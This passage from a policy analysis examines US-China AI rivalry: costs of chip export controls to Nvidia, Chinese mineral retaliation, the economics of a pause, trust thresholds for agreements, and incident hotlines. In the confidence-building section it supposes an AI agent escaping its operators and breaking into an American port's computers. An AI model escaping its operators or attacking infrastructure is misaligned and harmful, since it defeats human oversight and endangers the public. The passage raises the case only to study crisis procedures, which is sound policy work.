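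Research spending may not follow revenue so closely either. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so it has enough money to fund new designs. But a smaller market makes research less profitable. If a new chip costs $5 billion to develop and would bring in $6 billion of profit with Chinese customers but only $4.5 billion without them, even a very rich company will not develop it. ITIF considers its estimate cautious because chipmakers usually spend a smaller share of their revenue on research when revenue falls. Crosignani and colleagues' result on capital spending doesn't settle how closely research follows revenue, because capital spending goes mainly on buildings and equipment.

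### Nvidia's losses

Nvidia has lost more Chinese business than any other American AI company, and its accounts show how much.

| Financial year ending in late January | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

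These figures, from Nvidia's filings as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, go by the location of the customer's headquarters and cover everything Nvidia sells. Sales of AI chips inside China fell much further. By November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), Nvidia's share of that market had gone from a peak of 95% to essentially nothing. (Its share for 2025 as a whole was far higher, partly because it sold a lot of H20s early in the year.)

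The clearest loss came from the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. When Washington began to require a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold stock and parts it had already promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Some of the stock was still usable after Trump changed his mind. By late August Beijing had turned against the chip and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it, but the company still hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in one quarter if restrictions eased.

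Nvidia's estimate of what it is missing is much larger. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that China could be a $50 billion market for the company, growing by 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). At that rate it would be worth $75 billion in 2026, about as much as ITIF's estimate for all types of American chips. Huang was then lobbying for looser controls, so he had reason to give a high estimate.

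Huang's figure also omits the effect of China's own restrictions. China bars government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure from using the H200, according to *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China* (Kanchwala, 2026), and it has blocked large-scale imports for everyone else. If Washington dropped every control, Nvidia would probably still sell far less in China than Huang suggested, so American controls account for only part of the difference.

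### When somebody else wants the chips

In November the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on remote access would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the rule would not reduce revenue. In early December she said that demand for chips still exceeded supply and that the cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were mostly finding other customers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. Nvidia kept its forecast of 75% growth for the financial year ending in January 2028.

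Kress had reason to reassure investors, just as Huang had reason to emphasize the problems to politicians. But the chip shortage is real, and it supports her account. A factory that can sell everything it makes loses little when one group of customers disappears, and other buyers gain because they get their chips sooner.

Crosignani and colleagues found the opposite. The suppliers they studied could not replace lost customers within three years, most likely because the majority sold products that were not scarce. The cost of export controls therefore depends on the market. It is low for AI chips now but could become high if demand weakened. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of parts and factory capacity, more than half of it in the coming financial year, so the loss of Chinese sales would hurt it badly if American customers cut back.

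Finished chips can also go to waste. The roughly 600,000 H200s that Beijing has kept waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each. If a chip is useful for four years, they lose about $4 billion in value each year they sit there, and nobody gains from that loss.

### What scarce compute costs China

China's costs are harder to estimate than Nvidia's. Because of the chip shortage, Chinese companies spend more on electricity to run weaker chips, pay higher prices for smuggled chips, and use more of their engineers' time. Money that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia is a transfer within the Chinese economy, and is a loss only to the extent that Huawei's chips do less work for the price.

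The largest cost is probably the AI services that companies never got to run. Chinese buyers ordered about $54 billion of H200s, so they must have expected the chips to be worth at least that much. Their loss from not having the chips is about $11 billion if the chips would have earned 20% more than their price, and $54 billion if they would have earned double. We can therefore infer very little about the loss from the value of the orders, and any estimate has to rest on a guess about what the companies would have done with the chips.

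Scarcity pushed China's developers to find cheaper methods, which partly offset these costs, though nobody can say how many of those methods they would have found anyway.

### Rare earths and the truce

Chinese retaliation can do more damage than the value of the goods China withholds, because a cheap missing part can hold up an expensive product. If a carmaker can't get $50 worth of magnets for a motor, it can't finish a $40,000 car.

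China is well placed to do this. It produced 91% of the world's refined rare earths for magnets in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also accounts for 99% of the world's basic gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

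Beijing has tightened its mineral controls several times since late 2024, and not always because of chips. The best-known steps were these:

- **December 2024:** China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, soon after the Biden administration had expanded its chip controls.
- **April 2025:** It required licences for seven rare earths after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.
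- **October 2025:** It added more rare earths and claimed control over any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A machine worth $1 million would have needed only $1,000 worth.

Trump answered the October rules by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software. By then, magnet shortages had threatened production in industries from carmaking to robotics, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. Only the first of these steps was plainly a reply to chip controls, so much of the harm from the rare-earth dispute should be counted as a cost of the tariffs rather than of selective export controls.

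Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. In return for lower American tariffs, Beijing postponed the October rules but kept the April ones, as Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) noted. The White House announced that China would issue "general licences", which let a seller make repeated shipments to an approved buyer for up to three years. Two weeks later Beijing had not confirmed this, and exporters had seen no change.

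A year later, the two governments were still arguing about whether promises had been kept. In early November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent urged China to "fully and immediately" carry out its Busan commitments. The two governments still extended the truce to 10 January 2027. China's separate suspension of the December 2024 ban now runs to 27 January.

American civilian companies can buy China's critical minerals, but mostly under licences that Chinese officials can delay. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing rules remain and that China still forbids sales to American military users. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, which gives China another reason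 to keep its controls. The United States has signed supply deals with Australia and several Asian countries, but new mines and refineries will take years to open.

### The price of racing and the price of restraint

| Cost | Full competition | Partial cooperation | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost American chip sales | Up to $77 billion a year at 2024 levels, if nobody else buys the chips | Sales of the most advanced chips, at little cost during a shortage | Few, unless Beijing keeps buying Chinese |
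| Mineral supply | Each side cuts off what it can | Open, but with interruptions and threats | Mostly open |
| Duplicated industry | High | Moderate | Low |
| Checking and compliance | Policing of smugglers | Licences, customer checks and chip testing | Inspectors, meters and new security hardware |
| Delay to AI | Little from policy, some from dearer inputs | Some in China | Large in both countries if they pause |

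Duplicated investment is the largest cost of full competition and among the hardest to measure. China would pay to reproduce machines it could otherwise buy from the Netherlands, and the United States would pay to build refineries like those China already has. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorized $280 billion for domestic research and manufacturing. The United States might have wanted some of that spending even without a quarrel with China, since relying on factories in Taiwan is risky. Some duplication is also useful because a second supplier provides insurance.

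There is also no sound way to tell how much, if any, of American companies' own spending comes from fear of China, because they mostly compete with one another. Just 5% of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 would be $32.5 billion, more than the lost sales in ITIF's 25% scenario. Extra military spending is no easier to isolate, because both countries would be arming over Taiwan even without AI.

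Under full cooperation, inspectors would be cheap. If a treaty covered 500 large data centres and posted ten inspectors at each, at $300,000 a year per inspector, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 0.2% of what those four companies planned to spend in 2026. Security hardware for millions of chips would cost more, but companies would worry most about losing secrets.

A pause would cost far more than any of this. Suppose each year's improvement in AI models adds $100 billion to annual output, on top of earlier gains. After ten years, the annual gain is $1 trillion. A one-year pause at the start would reduce the gain by $100 billion in each of the ten years, or $1 trillion in total. The loss would be smaller if companies kept finding new uses for existing models, which a pause on training would allow. It would be larger if AI speeds up its own improvement, as supporters of a race expect.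 The $100 billion is an invented figure, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

A pause would affect Nvidia's suppliers sooner than the rest of the economy. Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of purchases in the financial year that begins in late January 2027. If a pause cut its needs by a fifth, someone would have to bear the cost of about $40 billion of unwanted parts and factory time.

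The United States would also give up some or all of its lead. An American president would count this as a loss, but financially it would mostly be a transfer, since the profits that American companies lost by sharing the market would largely go to Chinese companies or to customers through lower prices.

### Costs against security

The case for chip controls looks strongest when chips are scarce. At the margin used above, Nvidia would earn about $40 billion on the two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered. If other customers want those chips or the factory capacity to make them, the United States can deny China the compute and lose very little money. In a glut, the same policy could cost the United States most of the $40 billion, plus any losses from Chinese retaliation.

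Whether export controls are worth even a small cost depends on their purpose. They probably do little to keep AI from the PLA, since Beijing can give the military priority. They might be good value as a way to slow Chinese frontier models. If controls cost the United States $20 billion a year and held China back by two more months, each month of delay would cost $10 billion a year. But China's lag has not clearly grown since the controls began, so the actual delay could be much shorter than two months, or zero.

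Retaliation can easily cost more than the lost sales. In 2025, China's mineral controls helped push the United States to back down in the trade war. A chip rule that costs Nvidia nothing can still be expensive if China responds by delaying magnet shipments to American factories.

A pause protects against a different danger, the loss of control over AI. At the hypothetical cost of $1 trillion, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. People who put the risk at 10% will find the pause well worth that cost, unlike people who think the risk is tiny.

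## What can be agreed under mutual suspicion

A pause protects people only if both governments keep to it, and each has reasons to expect the other to cheat. This distrust comes partly from real conflicts, above all over Taiwan, and partly from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions can alarm another into responding in kind even if neither wants to attack or dominate the other.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It first let selected organizations use Mythos to repair their own systems, and the group grew to 150 in 15 countries. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Most Americans would call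 this caution, but an official in Beijing could reasonably see that American banks were getting repairs that Chinese banks were not, and that a rival country had a tool for breaking into the Chinese ones. China's obvious answer is to build a similar model. When Zhipu released one later in the year, whatever its reasons, a congressional committee cited it as a threat.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI for hacking meets the second condition, because the same model can find software flaws for its owner to fix or exploit.

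### What each side suspects

Many people in Beijing suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. In his Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one unnamed person's remark, but it fits the official Chinese view that chip controls are an attempt to contain the country's rise.

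Washington suspects that Beijing wants talks in order to get chips or gain time to catch up. In September, Trump said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more, longer than most published estimates.

Trump's accusation against Beijing is the same one Beijing makes against Washington, and both are partly right. A limit on new models mostly slows the country that is ahead, while a limit on chips mostly slows the one that is behind. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to prefer the limit that falls on the other, and better communication would not remove that reason.

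### How much trust an agreement needs

Distrust does not rule out every agreement. Suppose an agreement gains a state G if the other side keeps it, and costs the state L if the other side cheats. If p is the chance that the other side complies, signing is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L), which is the trust threshold.

If a broad agreement to limit frontier AI has G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. L is large because a state that held back while its rival raced might fall permanently behind. If a narrow agreement, such as a channel for reporting accidents, has G = 2 and L = 1, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

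A government that puts the chance of compliance at 50% should expect to lose 10 from the broad agreement and gain 0.5 from the narrow one. The broad agreement is better only if the chance of compliance is above 78%. Katzke and Futerman's scores for racing and holding back fit the same formula. In their table, G is 8 and L is 1, which gives the one-in-nine threshold.

Early detection lowers L, because a state that catches its rival cheating can stop holding back. Suppose the loss from the broad agreement grows by 2.5 for every month the cheating goes unnoticed.

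| Months before the other side notices | L | Chance of compliance needed, with G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 60% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% |

If violations were detected within one month, the broad agreement would need less trust than the narrow one. Inspection can therefore substitute for trust, at least where inspectors can see what matters. It works much better for large training runs than for software inside a drone.

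Both states have to pass their own thresholds, which will differ. If American leaders think they are far ahead, they have more to lose from a broken agreement. The chance of compliance also varies between agreements. China might be very likely to report an accident that threatened both countries and much less likely to shut down a secret military project.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, uses two historical cases to argue that the United States should talk but sign nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. In both cases, the states that complied suffered the loss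 represented by L in the formula.

The cases differ in a way that weakens R Street's conclusion. Battleships are easy to count, and the naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so the other powers had warning and could start building. The biological convention had no inspections, and the Soviet programme stayed hidden for years. This history justifies avoiding unverified limits, but it is a poor argument against signing anything, since some commitments do little harm when the other side breaks them. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips are a rough equivalent, though counting them shows what a country could build rather than what it has built.

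### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have announced several steps on AI since 2024, none of which limits what either may build.

| Meeting | What they announced | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first official exchange on AI risks | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Follow a policy that each had its own reasons to follow |
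| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Hold talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel, a dialogue in November and a planned memorandum on military crises | Set up the channel, by no fixed date |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military operations | Unclear, because no written statement contains it |

The Geneva meeting followed a November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi in Woodside, California. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, reports that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about a kind of hotline for AI emergencies. But four people who attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department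 led a team of American technical experts, while China sent diplomats.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over nuclear launch. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side's policy depended on the other's. They think the two governments negotiated only when and where to make the statement.

That is why two governments that trusted each other so little could make the statement. If China secretly let software launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but no more than it would have been without the statement. The United States gave up nothing in return for China's word, so L was close to zero. The statement therefore shows very little about whether the two could agree on something that required a sacrifice.

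TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI. Bessent described a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. This subject is promising because neither government gains if a criminal gang gets such a model.

In September the two presidents agreed on the incident channel. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. China's one-page account of it gave few details.

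The newest step, an agreement on military AI, has the least clear terms. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting what the presidents agreed in two ways: that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

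If a general approved an air campaign and software then chose 1,000 targets and fired at them without further approval, the campaign would satisfy Bessent's second version, because a person launched it. But it would violate the first version 1,000 times, once for each target.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always stay "under human control" but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar reported that by late November neither government had said which operations count as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

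Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things that their officials write down later. But no written text sets out what Chinese or American commanders are now forbidden to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide which decisions the limits should cover.

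Trump and Xi may soon have a chance to settle some of this. The Associated Press expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. It would be their fourth meeting since May.

### Talking while tightening

The remote-access rule of 16 November tested whether talks can survive new export controls, and its timing was highly provocative. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Bessent had pushed for action for months and prevailed only hours before he and Trump left for Asia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the rules, had wanted a softer approach. Asked about the split, Trump declined to call either view wrong. He said, "One view is you don't want to insult China," and described the other as doing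 whatever was necessary.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the summit went ahead, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders rarely do for visitors. Afterwards China called the discussions "positive and constructive".

So controls and talks can coexist, at least for a few weeks and at this level of ambition. The evidence doesn't show much more than that, because Xi had other reasons to be friendly. The trade truce was due to expire in January, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration and wanted to stay close to the president, the person most likely to prevent more.

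The Shenzhen understanding also required little of either side, so it could survive almost any quarrel between them. Joint work on inspection equipment would take years and require engineers from both countries to meet regularly, and badly timed chip rules could interrupt it repeatedly.

Keeping chips off the agenda is difficult even when both governments try. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that even if the Americans said the export controls were not negotiable, Chinese officials would "certainly bring them up". The choice of negotiators makes this more likely. Bessent was due to discuss AI safety in Shenzhen with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, and the two men also handle the trade dispute, so they will probably have tariffs and minerals in mind when they discuss AI.

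### Chips for safety

If chips will come up anyway, Washington could offer to ease its export controls in exchange for safety commitments, since promises made for nothing in return tend to be empty. Remler sees scarce compute as the main obstacle to China's AI progress, so easing the controls is one of the few offers that might persuade Beijing to accept real safety obligations, such as independent tests before release or a ban on publishing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons. An offer would also answer the suspicion that safety is a pretext for holding China back, since a country with that aim would not be selling it chips.

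A deal that trades chips for a Chinese safety promise would be harder for the United States to reverse than for China, because China could drop its promise in a day, while the United States could not take back chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

Sending chips in batches can lower the chance of compliance the United States needs before it signs. Suppose China's promise is worth 6 to the United States if China keeps it, and sending the chips reduces the US advantage by 4 either way. The United States then gains 2 (G) if China complies and loses 4 (L) if it doesn't, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 67%. If it sent the chips in four equal batches, and caught any breach and stopped shipments after the first, L would fall to 1 and the threshold to 33%.

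Rented compute would suit the exchange better than exported chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer at once. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent large amounts of it in third countries for as long as they kept their safety commitments. The November rule would help, since it requires licences that BIS could grant or refuse. But Beijing would then depend on access that Washington could withdraw, and Washington's reversals over the H20 give it little reason to accept that. Beijing has its own trust threshold, so it might well demand chips on Chinese soil instead.

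Beijing may also want more in return than Washington is willing to give. It has kept out most of the H200 chips China could have bought, so permission to buy more would be worth little to Beijing. It would probably ask for newer chips or chipmaking tools, which Washington has more reason to withhold.

Singer, who would reject any such deal, also gives evidence that China may do safety work without being offered chips. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. If Chinese researchers are doing this work for China's own reasons, offering chips for it could teach Beijing to withhold safety measures until it gets something in return.

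A large chips-for-safety deal looks unwise while neither side can verify that the other is keeping its commitments. A small deal that would trade rented compute for a promise inspectors could test deserves more attention than it gets, though both governments currently seem uninterested in one.

### Keeping the talks technical

MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks in which neither side trades concessions. Experts from government agencies in both countries would meet often to compare how they test and control AI. They would start with a few risks that they can treat as technical problems, such as hacking, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and faulty output that damages power grids or other vital systems.

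Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic. Each country would make its own AI safer, out of self-interest, and tell the other how. This needs almost no trust because there is no bargain for either country to break.

Others want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire thinks they should aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI hacking and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo's version is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. They write that red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

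Some Chinese scholars also favour separate tracks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the AFP news agency in May that leaving chip exports to other meetings could improve the atmosphere. Open-weight models, which Chinese companies use to spread their technology around the world, are a sensitive subject for Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see an American push to limit these models through the talks as a backdoor attempt to make China less competitive.

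Technical talks have risks. RAND warned that some tests could help a rival build a more dangerous model. Singer would bar both sides from sharing specialist knowledge of biology or explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data.

The bigger weakness is that sharing test methods does not restrain either country. The two countries could regularly exchange good tests and still race to build systems that fail them. The talks are useful against dangers that neither government wants, such as terrorists with a stolen model. They are much less useful for military AI, because each government wants capabilities that worry the other.

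The talks also need the right people, and the problem in Geneva could recur. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. R Street complains that the American side has put a Treasury secretary in charge of a subject for engineers. But engineers cannot commit a government to anything, so senior politicians are useful if they bring experts with them.

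### Ways to build confidence

A working channel for AI incidents would be a good start. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists situations in which officials would need to reach technically capable counterparts quickly. An autonomous system might malfunction, thieves might spread a frontier model's weights online, or a hijacked AI system might attack infrastructure in several countries. The two governments already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link, but according to the proposal, these lack speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Lawfare published a case for a dedicated line as early as June 2024, soon after the Geneva talks.

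Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into the computers of an American port, and Beijing calls to say that the agent has escaped its operators. Washington has to decide whether to believe this, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Procedures agreed in advance might solve this problem, which a phone line alone does not. Beijing could hand over the agent's logs, name the servers it was using and shut them down while American technicians watched the attack stop. A government that had ordered the attack could take some of these steps too, but it would have to give up the attack to do so.

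A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings so that officials know one another before an emergency. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI dialogue could be cancelled in the same way, perhaps during the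 kind of crisis it was meant to handle.

A government can adopt restraints on AI even if its rival refuses to negotiate. It could announce that it will keep AI out of nuclear launch systems, or delay a dangerous model until it has finished its own tests, and then see whether its rival does something similar. It can start with small steps and stop if the rival does not respond.

Restraint can be misread, as with Mythos. China's Commerce Ministry has discussed curbs on publishing models. These would help keep the models away from terrorists, but Washington could easily conclude that China had something to hide. The ministry could reduce this suspicion by explaining its reasons before imposing the curbs and giving foreign testers limited access to the models.

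Unofficial dialogues, often called "Track 2", can explore ideas that officials can't yet discuss. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of them at universities and think tanks in both countries. They are inexpensive, and participants can make proposals that their governments are free to disown, but the dialogues cannot commit either government to anything. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, calls them valuable but says there is no substitute for direct talks between governments.

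ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests an official working group that starts with low-stakes information sharing and gradually moves to real technical and political cooperation. Each kept promise would raise p for the next one. This is sensible, but a state that planned to cheat on a large agreement would have good reason to keep the small ones first. A record of reporting accidents honestly is therefore only weak evidence that a state would keep an agreement on frontier training. It is better evidence that the officials involved are competent and can be reached.

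The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the talks require mutual self-interest, not trust. That is right for narrow agreements, which mostly commit each side to doing what it would want to do anyway. A broad agreement would also require a good deal of trust or inspection, because each side would give up something it wanted.

### Which options the two governments could carry out

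Full competition is the easiest option to begin, because it requires no trust and either government can start alone, but it is harder to sustain. Both governments have repeatedly moved toward it and then stepped back, most clearly in 2025, when China's mineral controls helped push Washington into a truce. Each can hurt the other so badly that full competition would require more tolerance for economic pain than either has shown so far.

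Full cooperation is out of reach for now. It would need something like the 75% threshold or very fast detection, and the inspection equipment will not be ready for at least a year or two. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and a later president might still withdraw from it.

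American politics could make agreement easier or harder. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Yet William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats in the new Congress to demand stricter chip controls, which would make Beijing more suspicious. A serious accident might do more than any election. Washington and Moscow went without a hotline through the most dangerous years of the early Cold War, then agreed on one eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But nobody can count on an accident that changes minds without being catastrophic.

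Partial cooperation is feasible because the two governments are already doing it, to a very limited extent. They have held talks, promised a channel and kept meeting while export controls tightened. The easiest next steps would be to write down which incidents the channel covers and to compare methods of testing civilian models. Defining a "major military operation" would be harder because each military would have to reveal something about how it uses AI.

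The arrangement's main weakness is that it depends on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, and an understanding that exists only in the leaders' memories could disappear when he leaves. If they meet in Florida in mid-December, they could set a start date for the incident channel, which would require almost nothing of either country. Failure to agree on even that would mean that harder agreements are a long way off.
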